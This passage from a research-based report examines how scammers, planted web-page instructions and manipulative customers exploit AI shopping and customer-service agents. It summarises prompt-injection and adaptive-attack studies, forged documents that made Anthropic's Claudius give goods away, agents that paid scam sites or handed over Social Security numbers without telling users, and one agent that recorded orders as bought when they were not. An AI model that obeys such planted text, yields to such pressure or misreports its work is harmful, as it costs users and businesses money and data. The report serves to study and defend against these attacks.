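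Detailed instructions to check the basket and the total cut the failure rate for extra items to between 11 and 27 per cent, depending on the model, but the agents still accepted 75 to 100 per cent of inflated totals. The instructions also made shopping less reliable. GPT-5.1 completed 53 per cent of purchases with an extra item under the general warning, but only 9 per cent under the detailed instructions. Shi and colleagues did not test human shoppers, who may also overlook a total that is 20 per cent too high.

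The most extensive evidence on models from 2026 comes from ScamWorld, which Wu and colleagues built from 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages. They reconstructed the sites so that agents could use them without sending anyone real money, and made sure a warning sign appeared before the final step, such as making a payment or submitting a password. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites. In a separate experiment, they asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam.

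| Model | Took the final step on scam sites | Recognised scams when asked | Wrongly called legitimate sites scams | Completed tasks on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% | 100% |

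The ability to recognise scams does not explain the differences between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams when asked, but it took the final step less often than every other model except GPT-5.6 Luna. Overall, the models recognised 97 per cent of the scam sites when asked, including 95 per cent of those where they had gone ahead. While carrying out a task, they stopped and reported something suspicious only 75 per cent of the time.

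The agents were far more careful with sensitive information than with money. They went ahead with 28 per cent of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This contrasts sharply with Sonnet 4's behaviour at the fake vacuum cleaner shop, although the tests and models differ. In 45 per cent of the cases where an agent went ahead, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a rental deposit to a private owner, then paid it even though the site stated that it would not count towards the rent.

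Agents that raised a concern but still went ahead usually gave the user's request as the reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. A human assistant given $200 to rent a car would probably not take the budget as permission to pay a stranger $150 for nothing. Some agents also distinguished between a budget and permission, and stopped because the user had not agreed to the site's terms.

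Three of the models were also tested with a sentence added to the request, warning that some sites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. This reduced the share of scams in which they went ahead by 24 percentage points, almost to zero, and reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. Shi and colleagues' general warning was much less effective, perhaps because it did not tell the agents to check anything, or because their models were older and a wrong total is harder to notice than a fraudulent shop.

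Every ScamWorld task began with the agent already on the scam site, so these rates do not measure what share of real purchases would go wrong. If, hypothetically, one purchase in 1,000 led to a scam site, a 28 per cent failure rate would mean one lost payment in about 3,600 purchases. The researchers had to add the telltale claim or condition themselves to roughly half of the scam sites, and real fraudsters may hide it better. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

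The six models were also not the strongest available in late 2026, and several were cheaper versions. They may still be realistic examples. In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, a report for the security company F-Secure, Kankaala expects companies to run shopping agents on cheap models to save money.

Neither ScamWorld nor the security firms' reports describe a customer whose agent lost real money to a scam. Human shoppers suffered the documented losses, but the tests suggest that many of the same scams would work on agents.

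### Nudges and the first offer

Sellers can also influence an agent's choice by adding a short message to a product. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in a simulated shop at MIT. An agent had to choose between two similar products, one of which the researchers had labelled, for example, as a best seller, an expert's choice or about to sell out. Behavioural scientists call such messages nudges when they influence a choice without removing any options. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same products.

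The table shows how many percentage points the probability of choosing a product changed when it had the higher rating, the lower price or the nudge.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| o3 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Eight of the 17 models responded to nudges more strongly than people did, and nine responded less strongly, so the nudge results do not support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored almost everything and chose whichever product it saw first. The human figures are also imprecise because they come from only 30 people, and only the effect of the nudge was statistically significant.

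Some models reacted much more strongly to nudges when both products had the same price and rating. The effect reached 62 points for GPT-4o and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also saw no pictures, and the researchers did not test people under these conditions, so the large effects may partly reflect how little else the agents had to choose by.

A buyer with no other preferences may reasonably take the better-rated of two similar products, so strong reactions to ratings are not necessarily a mistake. But they make fake ratings more valuable to a fraudster, which raises B in the net-gain formula. If a false rating moves a human buyer by 5 points and an agent by 60, the fraudster gains 12 times as many extra sales from the agent. Users can partly protect themselves by stating what they want. When the researchers told six of the models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the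 nudges had almost no effect.

Agents may also deal directly with other agents. Microsoft researchers studied this in a simulated market, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe. In its larger version, 100 buyer agents looked for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The buyers could search, send questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

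U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of a purchase that meets every requirement, and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set V at twice the average price. For a meal that costs $20 on average, V is $40, so a suitable meal at that price leaves the customer $20 better off. If the restaurant falsely promises the outdoor seating that the customer asked for, F is 0 and the customer loses $20, a result $40 worse than an honest sale.

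Some businesses in the experiment claimed awards they had not won, invented satisfied customers or spread fear about their competitors. Others planted instructions for the buyers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, while two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, gave more of their payments to businesses with false awards and invented customers.

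Resisting false claims did not lead the agents to compare offers. They accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that took the first offer every time in some conditions. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it means a dishonest business would gain more from answering quickly than from inventing awards.

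Agents also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the extra results led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived first. A human buyer in no hurry might ask for a second quote. ScamWorld used newer models but did not test whether they would ask for one.

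### Instructions planted in web pages

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page together, and can't reliably tell them apart. In one of Guardio's tests, invisible text on a page led Comet to press a button that downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but it could have contained malware. In Magentic Marketplace, planted instructions often diverted every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the business that planted them.

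Where an agent finds an instruction may affect whether it follows it. For *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland created a website for a fictional refrigerator. They posted about the refrigerator on the forum Reddit, where few real users would find the posts. An agent from Anthropic gave away card details in 10 out of 10 trials when it reached the website through such a post, but in none of 10 when the researchers sent it straight there.

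Ten trials each are enough to show a real difference, but not its cause. Li and colleagues attribute it to the agent's trust in a well-known forum. But the post also contained an instruction to continue to the website and complete the request there, and the agent did not see this instruction when it went straight to the site. Testing the same instruction on an unknown forum could have separated the two explanations.

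Kankaala's experiment falls between prompt injection and an ordinary scam. She built an agent on a model from Anthropic's cheaper Haiku series, stored personal details in its memory and asked it to buy a coat in a mock marketplace. A planted review promised a discount code on another website, which asked for a name, date of birth and Social Security number. The agent gave the site these details in 12 of 100 runs and almost never told the user.

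Kankaala calls this an indirect prompt injection, but she notes that a human shopper might well follow the link. A person might reconsider, though, when a shop asks for a Social Security number in return for a discount on a coat. The 12 per cent figure is weak evidence about commercial agents, because she deliberately gave hers vague instructions and F-Secure sells security products. The agent did not seem to fall for crude commands to ignore its instructions, but the review worked because it looked like part of the shopping.

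Even a rate of 12 per cent would be dangerous if agents met such reviews often. If each encounter carried an independent 12 per cent risk, the chance of giving away the data at least once in five encounters would be

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

Developers have since made models much more resistant to known injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, but the success rates were only between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent, even though the attackers could see the whole conversation. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, some Gemini and Claude models failed against less than 1 per cent of injections reused from such a contest.

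Attackers succeed far more often when they can revise their text after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. The table gives the success rates for four of the models. The last column covers only attacks that tried to make the agent change something, such as by making a purchase, and not those that tried to make it give the user a false answer.

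| Model | Fixed injection | Adapted injection | Adapted, to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 5 to a persistent attacker, but a test that only repeated known injections would have ranked it as safer. The 2025 finding that simple planted instructions could take over commercial agents is now largely out of date for the best models, but prompt injection remains a problem. The last column matters more to a thief than the one before it, because getting an agent to buy something is usually worth more than getting it to mislead its user.

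The 64 attempts may overstate what an attacker could do against a stranger's agent, because the researchers' system confirmed each success. Someone who plants text in a product review may never find out who read it, but he can get that feedback by practising on his own copy of the agent.

### One attack on many copies

A scam that fools one person may fail with the next, but every copy of a shopping agent uses the same model and often the same instructions. Guardio argues that a scammer who can break one model no longer needs to trick millions of people separately.

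Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people visit a fake shop and each has a 1 per cent chance of paying. The fraudster can expect about 100 victims. Now suppose that 10,000 copies of one agent visit instead, and that any given version of the shop has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the model. If the fraudster privately tries 64 versions on his own copy, he will find one that works with probability

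1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

He can then show that version to everyone. If the agent always responded the same way, all 10,000 copies would pay. Real agents vary from run to run, as Guardio's and Kankaala's did, but an attack that worked only 12 per cent of the time would still produce 1,200 victims. Practising on his own copy of an agent also keeps q, the probability of punishment, close to zero, whereas trying 64 stories on a shop assistant would attract attention.

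An attack that works on one model may also work on others. In the public contest, attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while those that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A skilled attacker might therefore develop attacks against the most robust model first. In BrowseSafe++, attacks adapted separately for each model succeeded against all seven on 28 per cent of the tasks. This shows a shared weakness, but not that the same text would work on all of them.

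Sellers who break no rules can also take advantage of preferences that agents share. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that chose one of eight products on a page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an AI system rewrote a product's description to appeal to such agents, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments after a single revision. A dishonest seller could use the same method to find the most persuasive false description.

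Copies of an agent are less alike in practice than in the calculation, because companies give them different instructions, memories and tools. Li and colleagues expect these differences to make some attacks harder to transfer. Different models also vary in their decisions. On 105 ScamWorld tasks, they raised the same main concern but disagreed on whether to go ahead. A market in which shoppers use many different agents is therefore safer from a single attack than one in which nearly everyone uses the same agent.

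A company can also correct every copy of an agent at once. It could easily add ScamWorld's one-sentence warning to millions of agents, whereas no government could make millions of people read a warning before each purchase. Allouah and colleagues found that an update switched Gemini 2.5 Flash from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row. An update could suddenly make a fraudster's carefully tested page useless, although it could also introduce a new weakness in every copy.

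However, somebody has to discover the attack first. A person who has paid a fake shop may remember the address and complain when the goods don't arrive. Kankaala's agent usually reported only that the discount code had not worked, so its user had no reason to complain about the stolen data. In 220 ScamWorld cases, agents raised a specific concern before going ahead, but in 164 of these the concern appeared only in the model's internal reasoning, which a user would not normally read.

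## Trials and cases of people manipulating agents that serve customers

A shop's written policy may promise a new kettle to anyone whose kettle arrives broken, but it probably doesn't address a customer who reports a third broken kettle in a month. A clerk who recognises the voice or the story will hesitate, and can ask a colleague whether she has heard it too. Clerks also dislike being fooled, especially in front of colleagues, so they have a personal reason to check a request that the policy technically allows.

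A customer-service agent does none of this unless its developers build in a substitute. Companies want these agents because they work all night and can talk to thousands of people at once. But a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the company stores a record and gives it to the model, so a customer whose story fails can close the window and try a different story. The coin-toss experiments also suggest that having no person to lie to makes some people less honest.

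Suppose a customer's attempt to manipulate an agent succeeds with probability s, gains him B if it succeeds, and takes time worth c. The attempt is worth making if sB is greater than c. To use invented figures, if s is 2 per cent, B is $50 and c is 50 cents, each attempt gains him $1 on average for 50 cents' worth of time. If the agent forgets every failure, he can keep trying until he succeeds, which takes 50 attempts on average, or $25 worth of time for a $50 gain. A human clerk who recognises him on the second attempt reduces s to almost zero, so he effectively gets only one try.

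### An AI shopkeeper at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, to have an agent built on its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop for Anthropic's San Francisco staff for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes this first phase. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat program Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves.

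Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much easier to manipulate on price. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

One employee questioned whether a 25 per cent staff discount made sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. After some discussion, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. With 25 per cent off, the shop loses money on anything marked up by less than a third. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to agree, and also found substantial problems with learning and memory.

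The shop also lost money for reasons other than manipulation. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they had cost. Claudius had often quoted prices for them without doing any research.

### Procedures and an artificial boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up, published in December 2025, reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system to track customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. The developers told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which raised its prices and made its promised deliveries slower but more realistic. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared.

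Anthropic counted these required procedures among its most effective changes. They replace some of what a clerk would remember or look up. But the company changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase, without a control group, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

The developers also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But while Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite Seymour's involvement.

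Seymour used the same underlying model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. A human clerk can ask a colleague with different experience, who may know the customer or have fallen for the same story before. A second copy of the same model is less useful, though it can still help if it has different instructions or information.

Neither agent was good at judging who had authority. During a vote on a name for the boss, an employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had chosen the same name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. After a further suggestion, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's supervisors had to take back control.

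Claudius also handled theft poorly. When an employee reported people taking goods without paying, it proposed sending the thieves a demand for payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until another employee pointed out that it had no power to hire anyone.

### Seventy journalists and a forged board decision

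Anthropic next invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to test both versions. To Vima, a Greek news outlet, carries the account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The machine was a cabinet and a refrigerator with a touchscreen. It had no locks or sensors and relied on the honour system and a camera that Stern had attached.

The first version of Claudius, again built on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with it over several hours and gave it a false story about its identity and history. Claudius eventually declared that everything would be free for a day. Another journalist invented a company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also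 approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away.

By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, or about $15 per journalist. The newsroom returned the PlayStation.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash in charge, at first rejected requests for lower prices. Long came back with forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on to Seymour, who resisted for a while, then accepted the decision, and everything was free again. A shop assistant who received such documents would probably have phoned the owner.

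Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because the conversation had grown too long for the model to handle well. If so, giving an agent more memory could create a new weakness, because a persistent customer can fill that memory with false claims. A useful record for a refund desk would be short and hard for customers to alter, such as the number of refunds an account has received.

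The trial probably overstates how often ordinary customers would succeed. Anthropic invited the journalists to break the system, so they faced no penalty and little shame, and their colleagues enjoyed the results. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions available to the public. But the trial is good evidence that profits are a poor measure of security. The second set-up had done reasonably well among Anthropic's employees, many of whom had stopped pressing it for discounts, but it then gave everything away to people who were still trying.

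### Trials in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial held before a conference organised by the magazine Fortune. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for the event, and tried to make it misbehave. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor tried to make a request look official with a fake letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff, but Vendo rejected it.

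This looks like progress from the forged board papers six months earlier, but it is only one letter. Lichtenberg describes it alongside requests for prohibited goods, which even the first Claudius refused, so a letter authorising free ordinary goods, such as sandwiches, might have been a harder test.

Vendo coped less well with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Nobody had to deceive Vendo to cause these errors, but a dishonest customer could benefit from them because a company whose records are wrong can't easily refute a claim that goods never arrived.

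At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, customers pick up a telephone to talk to Luna, the agent that sets the prices. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a customer who tried, without success, to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's profit margins. The shop also employs people to greet customers and restock the shelves, so the agent replaces the manager who decides on prices but not the staff in the shop.

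The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) describes Nibble, a bot that some businesses use to negotiate discounts with shoppers. Social media users tried to trick it into agreeing to absurd prices. Its co-founder, who had an obvious interest in saying so, said that none had succeeded.

### When a company has to keep its agent's promises

The best-known bargain of this kind dates from December 2023 and involved Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer whose website had a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* records that a user manipulated the chatbot into agreeing with any statement, and that it then agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. No sale followed, and a journalist quoted in another AI Incident Database report noted that the offer was not legally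 binding.

According to that report, the attack spread after a visitor asked the chatbot to write computer code and his screenshots drew thousands of likes and reposts. Others then competed to make it act against the dealer's interests. The publicity only encouraged the attackers, whereas a clerk who dislikes being fooled in public has a reason to be careful. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that a similar attempt on Ford dealers' chatbots failed soon afterwards.

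Courts have said more about honest customers than about those who manipulate agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided a small claim in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within that period, but the airline refused.

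To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The two flights should have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

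The requirement of reasonable reliance separates Moffatt from the man with the one-dollar car. Someone who told a chatbot to agree with everything can hardly claim that he trusted its answer. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but the distinction is sensible because it makes companies responsible for their agents' mistakes without rewarding people who cause them deliberately.

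In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa would also hold companies to their chatbots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. Apparent authority is what an employer has led a reasonable customer to believe an employee may do, and it can bind the employer even when the employee has exceeded what the employer actually allowed. Hinojosa argues that companies choose, train and supervise their chatbots, while customers can't tell which promises the company has authorised. Hinojosa adds that liability would only stop companies from passing the cost of their mistakes to customers, in answer to the likely objection that it would discourage them from trying new technology.

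Hinojosa's example is a small British business whose owner posted anonymously on Reddit in February 2026. Its chatbot was meant to answer questions outside working hours and had done so for over six months without trouble. Then a customer spent an hour flattering it and discussing hypothetical discounts. The chatbot invented a code for 25 per cent off and eventually raised the offer to 80 per cent. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit, and wrote the code in the comments because the checkout did not accept it. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

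As Hinojosa concedes, the customer's conduct makes this case easier than most. Few employees have apparent authority to give an 80% discount after an hour of flattery, and a customer who has to work that hard for one presumably knows that the employee lacks this authority.

Ordinary bargaining is harder to classify as manipulation. In June 2026, a man named Giacomelli was selling his BMW X3 to a Toronto dealership. According to The Autopian, its online representative, Quinn, offered him $27,162.79. He asked for $28,000, and Quinn said this sounded reasonable and suggested he come in that afternoon. Moments later, a sales consultant called to revoke the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot. The Drive reported that a lawyer thought it was reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to settle it. The dealership eventually honoured the offer.

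| Case | What the customer did | At stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, 2023 | Manipulated the chatbot | A new car for $1 | No sale |
| Air Canada, 2024 ruling | Asked a question | C$650.88 | Airline had to pay |
| British shop, 2026 | Pressed for a discount for an hour | 80% off an order of over £8,000 | Order cancelled |
| BMW Toronto, 2026 | Bargained normally | An offer of $27,162.79 | Offer honoured |

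In these four cases, only the honest customers got their money. The manipulators failed because the chatbots could make promises but could not carry them out. A salesman still had to hand over the car keys, and the British shop's checkout rejected a code that did not exist. Claudius, by contrast, lost real money because it controlled the prices customers paid. The cases that reach the news may be misleading. Someone who has obtained false refunds has no reason to publicize them, and the company may not know.

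### Accounts taken over through Meta's support tool

In the largest known case, hackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, had introduced to help people who were locked out. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that the hackers asked the assistant to connect somebody else's account to their own email address, and could then reset the password. Over the last weekend of May 2026, they defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

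The breach affected 20,225 people, according to a listing by the Office of the Maine Attorney General. It began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, which works out to an average of about 460 accounts a day. Krebs on Security reports that instructions began to spread on the messaging service Telegram the same day Meta discovered the breach, so publicity among the hackers may have led to the discovery.

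The Decoder treats 20,225 as a minimum, but SecurityWeek reports that Meta thought the true number might be smaller. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts hackers had probably entered. Some of these users may have been recovering their own accounts.

It is unclear how much persuasion the hackers needed. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes an assistant that followed instructions without verifying who gave them. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, refers to a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted" recovery system. According to CyberInsider, Meta said that the tool worked as intended and that the fault was a bug in separate code. The Decoder reports that this bug kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged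 to the account.

If Meta is right, a more sceptical model might not have helped much, because it would have relied on the same faulty check. A human clerk using the same software could have made the same mistake. But 460 resets a day would have required several clerks, and one of them might have questioned why a former president's White House was writing from a new address. The hackers said their method failed on any account with an additional login check, even a code sent by text message. That check worked because nobody could persuade the assistant to skip it. The Next Web reports that hackers were still taking over accounts a day after Meta announced that it had fixed the flaw.

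### Tests of policy-keeping, and human clerks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how reliably an agent follows a company's rules by having another language model play the customer. The agent is given the written policy and database of an imaginary shop or airline, and it passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state. An agent that grants a forbidden refund therefore fails, even if the conversation was polite. GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each shop task eight times, it passed all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of them.

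Models have since become much better at such tasks, but repeated trials are still useful. An agent that follows the policy in 90 per cent of independent conversations will follow it eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. A customer who returns eight times therefore has a better than even chance of finding a lapse, even though the company sees a 90 per cent success rate. Not every lapse would be in the customer's favour, though.

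Most of the simulated customers in *τ-bench* want something legitimate. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to simulate customers who try to get things the policy forbids. Attacks planned around that policy worked better than emotional pressure, threats or standard tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Simple defences helped but did not solve the problem. The attacker was again a language model, and the agents it attacked are now old.

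No published study appears to have tried the same deceptive requests on human clerks and AI agents. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that criminals also persuade human support staff to give them access to other people's accounts. The losses can be far larger than any in Anthropic's shop. In a 2025 lawsuit, the cleaning-products company Clorox alleged that help-desk staff at its contractor Cognizant had given a hacker passwords without checking who was calling, causing $380 million in damage. Cognizant denied responsibility.

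Even in Moffatt's case, a human employee had a chance to prevent the mistake. Moffatt called Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and the employee estimated the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed whether a traveller could apply for the fare after the flight.

A company that uses both human clerks and an agent could run the missing comparison between them fairly cheaply. It could hire testers, give them the same false stories, and randomly assign each one to a clerk or the agent, with some testers returning several times. The test would also need to include honest customers with unusual but valid claims, because measuring fraud losses alone would favor a clerk or agent that refused every refund.

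## Evidence on substitutes for the missing person

Few companies that remove a driver or clerk will want to pay for one again, so they look for cheaper ways to discourage attacks. Some of these substitutes have decades of field data, while others are little more than proposals.

### Cameras

Go-Ahead Northern, a bus company in northern England, was spending about £250,000 a year on damage to its driver-only double-deckers, much of it on the upper decks. Poyner's *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism* reports that the company put two cameras on one bus in November 1985. The driver could switch on the recorder when a noisy group boarded. Staff checked the bus after each run and watched the tape if they found damage. They could usually identify a child's school from the uniform or the bus stop, and they took the tape to the headteacher. One father refused to believe that his daughter had written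 on a window in lipstick, but he paid £25 after seeing the recording.

The company claimed that damage to this bus almost stopped within weeks. In August 1986, it put live cameras on a second bus at the same depot and dummy cameras on three more. By May 1987, the depot was repairing a third as many seat cushions as a year earlier, and it had cut its cleaning staff from six to two. Poyner puts the cost of the scheme at about £20,000 for the year and the savings at about £47,000.

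Only five of the depot's 80 or so buses had a camera of any kind. If damage was spread evenly, stopping it completely on those five would have reduced repairs by about 6 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come on buses without cameras. Poyner attributes this to children not knowing which buses were recording them. The company invited school parties to the depot and told them, falsely, that every bus had cameras, and a television programme had shown clips of children misbehaving. The children's perceived risk of punishment therefore rose much more than the actual risk.

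The study can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of the school visits and the publicity. It also has no comparison depot, and the repair records begin only after the first bus had started recording. Poyner warned that the children might eventually learn which buses had cameras.

Driverless taxis all have cameras, so their owners don't need to bluff, but the owners lack the follow-up that made the bus scheme work. Go-Ahead Northern could show a tape to a school and a parent, but a company that films an adult stranger on a city street has nobody comparable to show the video to.

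The evidence on fixed cameras is better. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) pooled four decades of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras, relative to places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and it was larger where staff actively monitored the cameras, but there was no significant reduction in violent crime. This suggests that cameras should protect a parked trailer better than a passenger facing an enraged attacker.

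Companies that sell cameras report larger effects. *Theft declining at CCTV-covered businesses, but petty crimes persist* (Moon, 2025) reports figures from S-1, South Korea's largest private security firm, showing that thefts at its clients' premises fell by about 33 per cent from 2022 to 2024. The national theft rate rose from 354.3 to 369.3 per 100,000 people between 2022 and 2023. S-1 also reports that thieves gave up in more than 38 per cent of attempts after noticing a camera or setting off a security response.

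These are a vendor's own figures, without case numbers or a comparison group. Businesses that pay for security may also lock up their cash more carefully. The 38 per cent includes thieves who left because guards were coming, so part of the effect still depends on people.

### Remote support

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 4 September 2026, police in San Francisco stopped a Waymo and arrested the boy and girl inside. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had pulled the car over and alerted emergency services because the riders were handling a gun. The gun was an untraceable homemade weapon that resembled an assault rifle. Two months earlier, a Waymo carrying 15-year-olds with toy guns had pulled into a parking lot to wait for the police, according to *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026).

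Remote staff may handle armed riders better than a driver could. A driver who saw a rifle on the back seat would have to get help without alarming the rider, while staff in another city would not be in danger. But riders are also easy to find because they booked through an account, whereas someone who attacks the car from the street can leave.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All of them refused to disclose how often these staff help the vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies were more open about what the staff may do. Aurora (2026) replied that its specialists can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and that the truck acts on the advice only if it can do so safely. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

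According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week.

3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

400,000 rides ÷ 168 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 34 rides per agent per hour

Waymo explained in its letter to Markey that these agents wait in a pool rather than watching the cars continuously. When a car's software sends a question, an agent answers it, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. Only a specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, police and riders in difficult situations. If shifts are divided in the same way as the workforce, that team has at most 35 people on duty, and probably fewer. This may be enough on an ordinary night, but an attack on dozens of cars at once could overwhelm the team.

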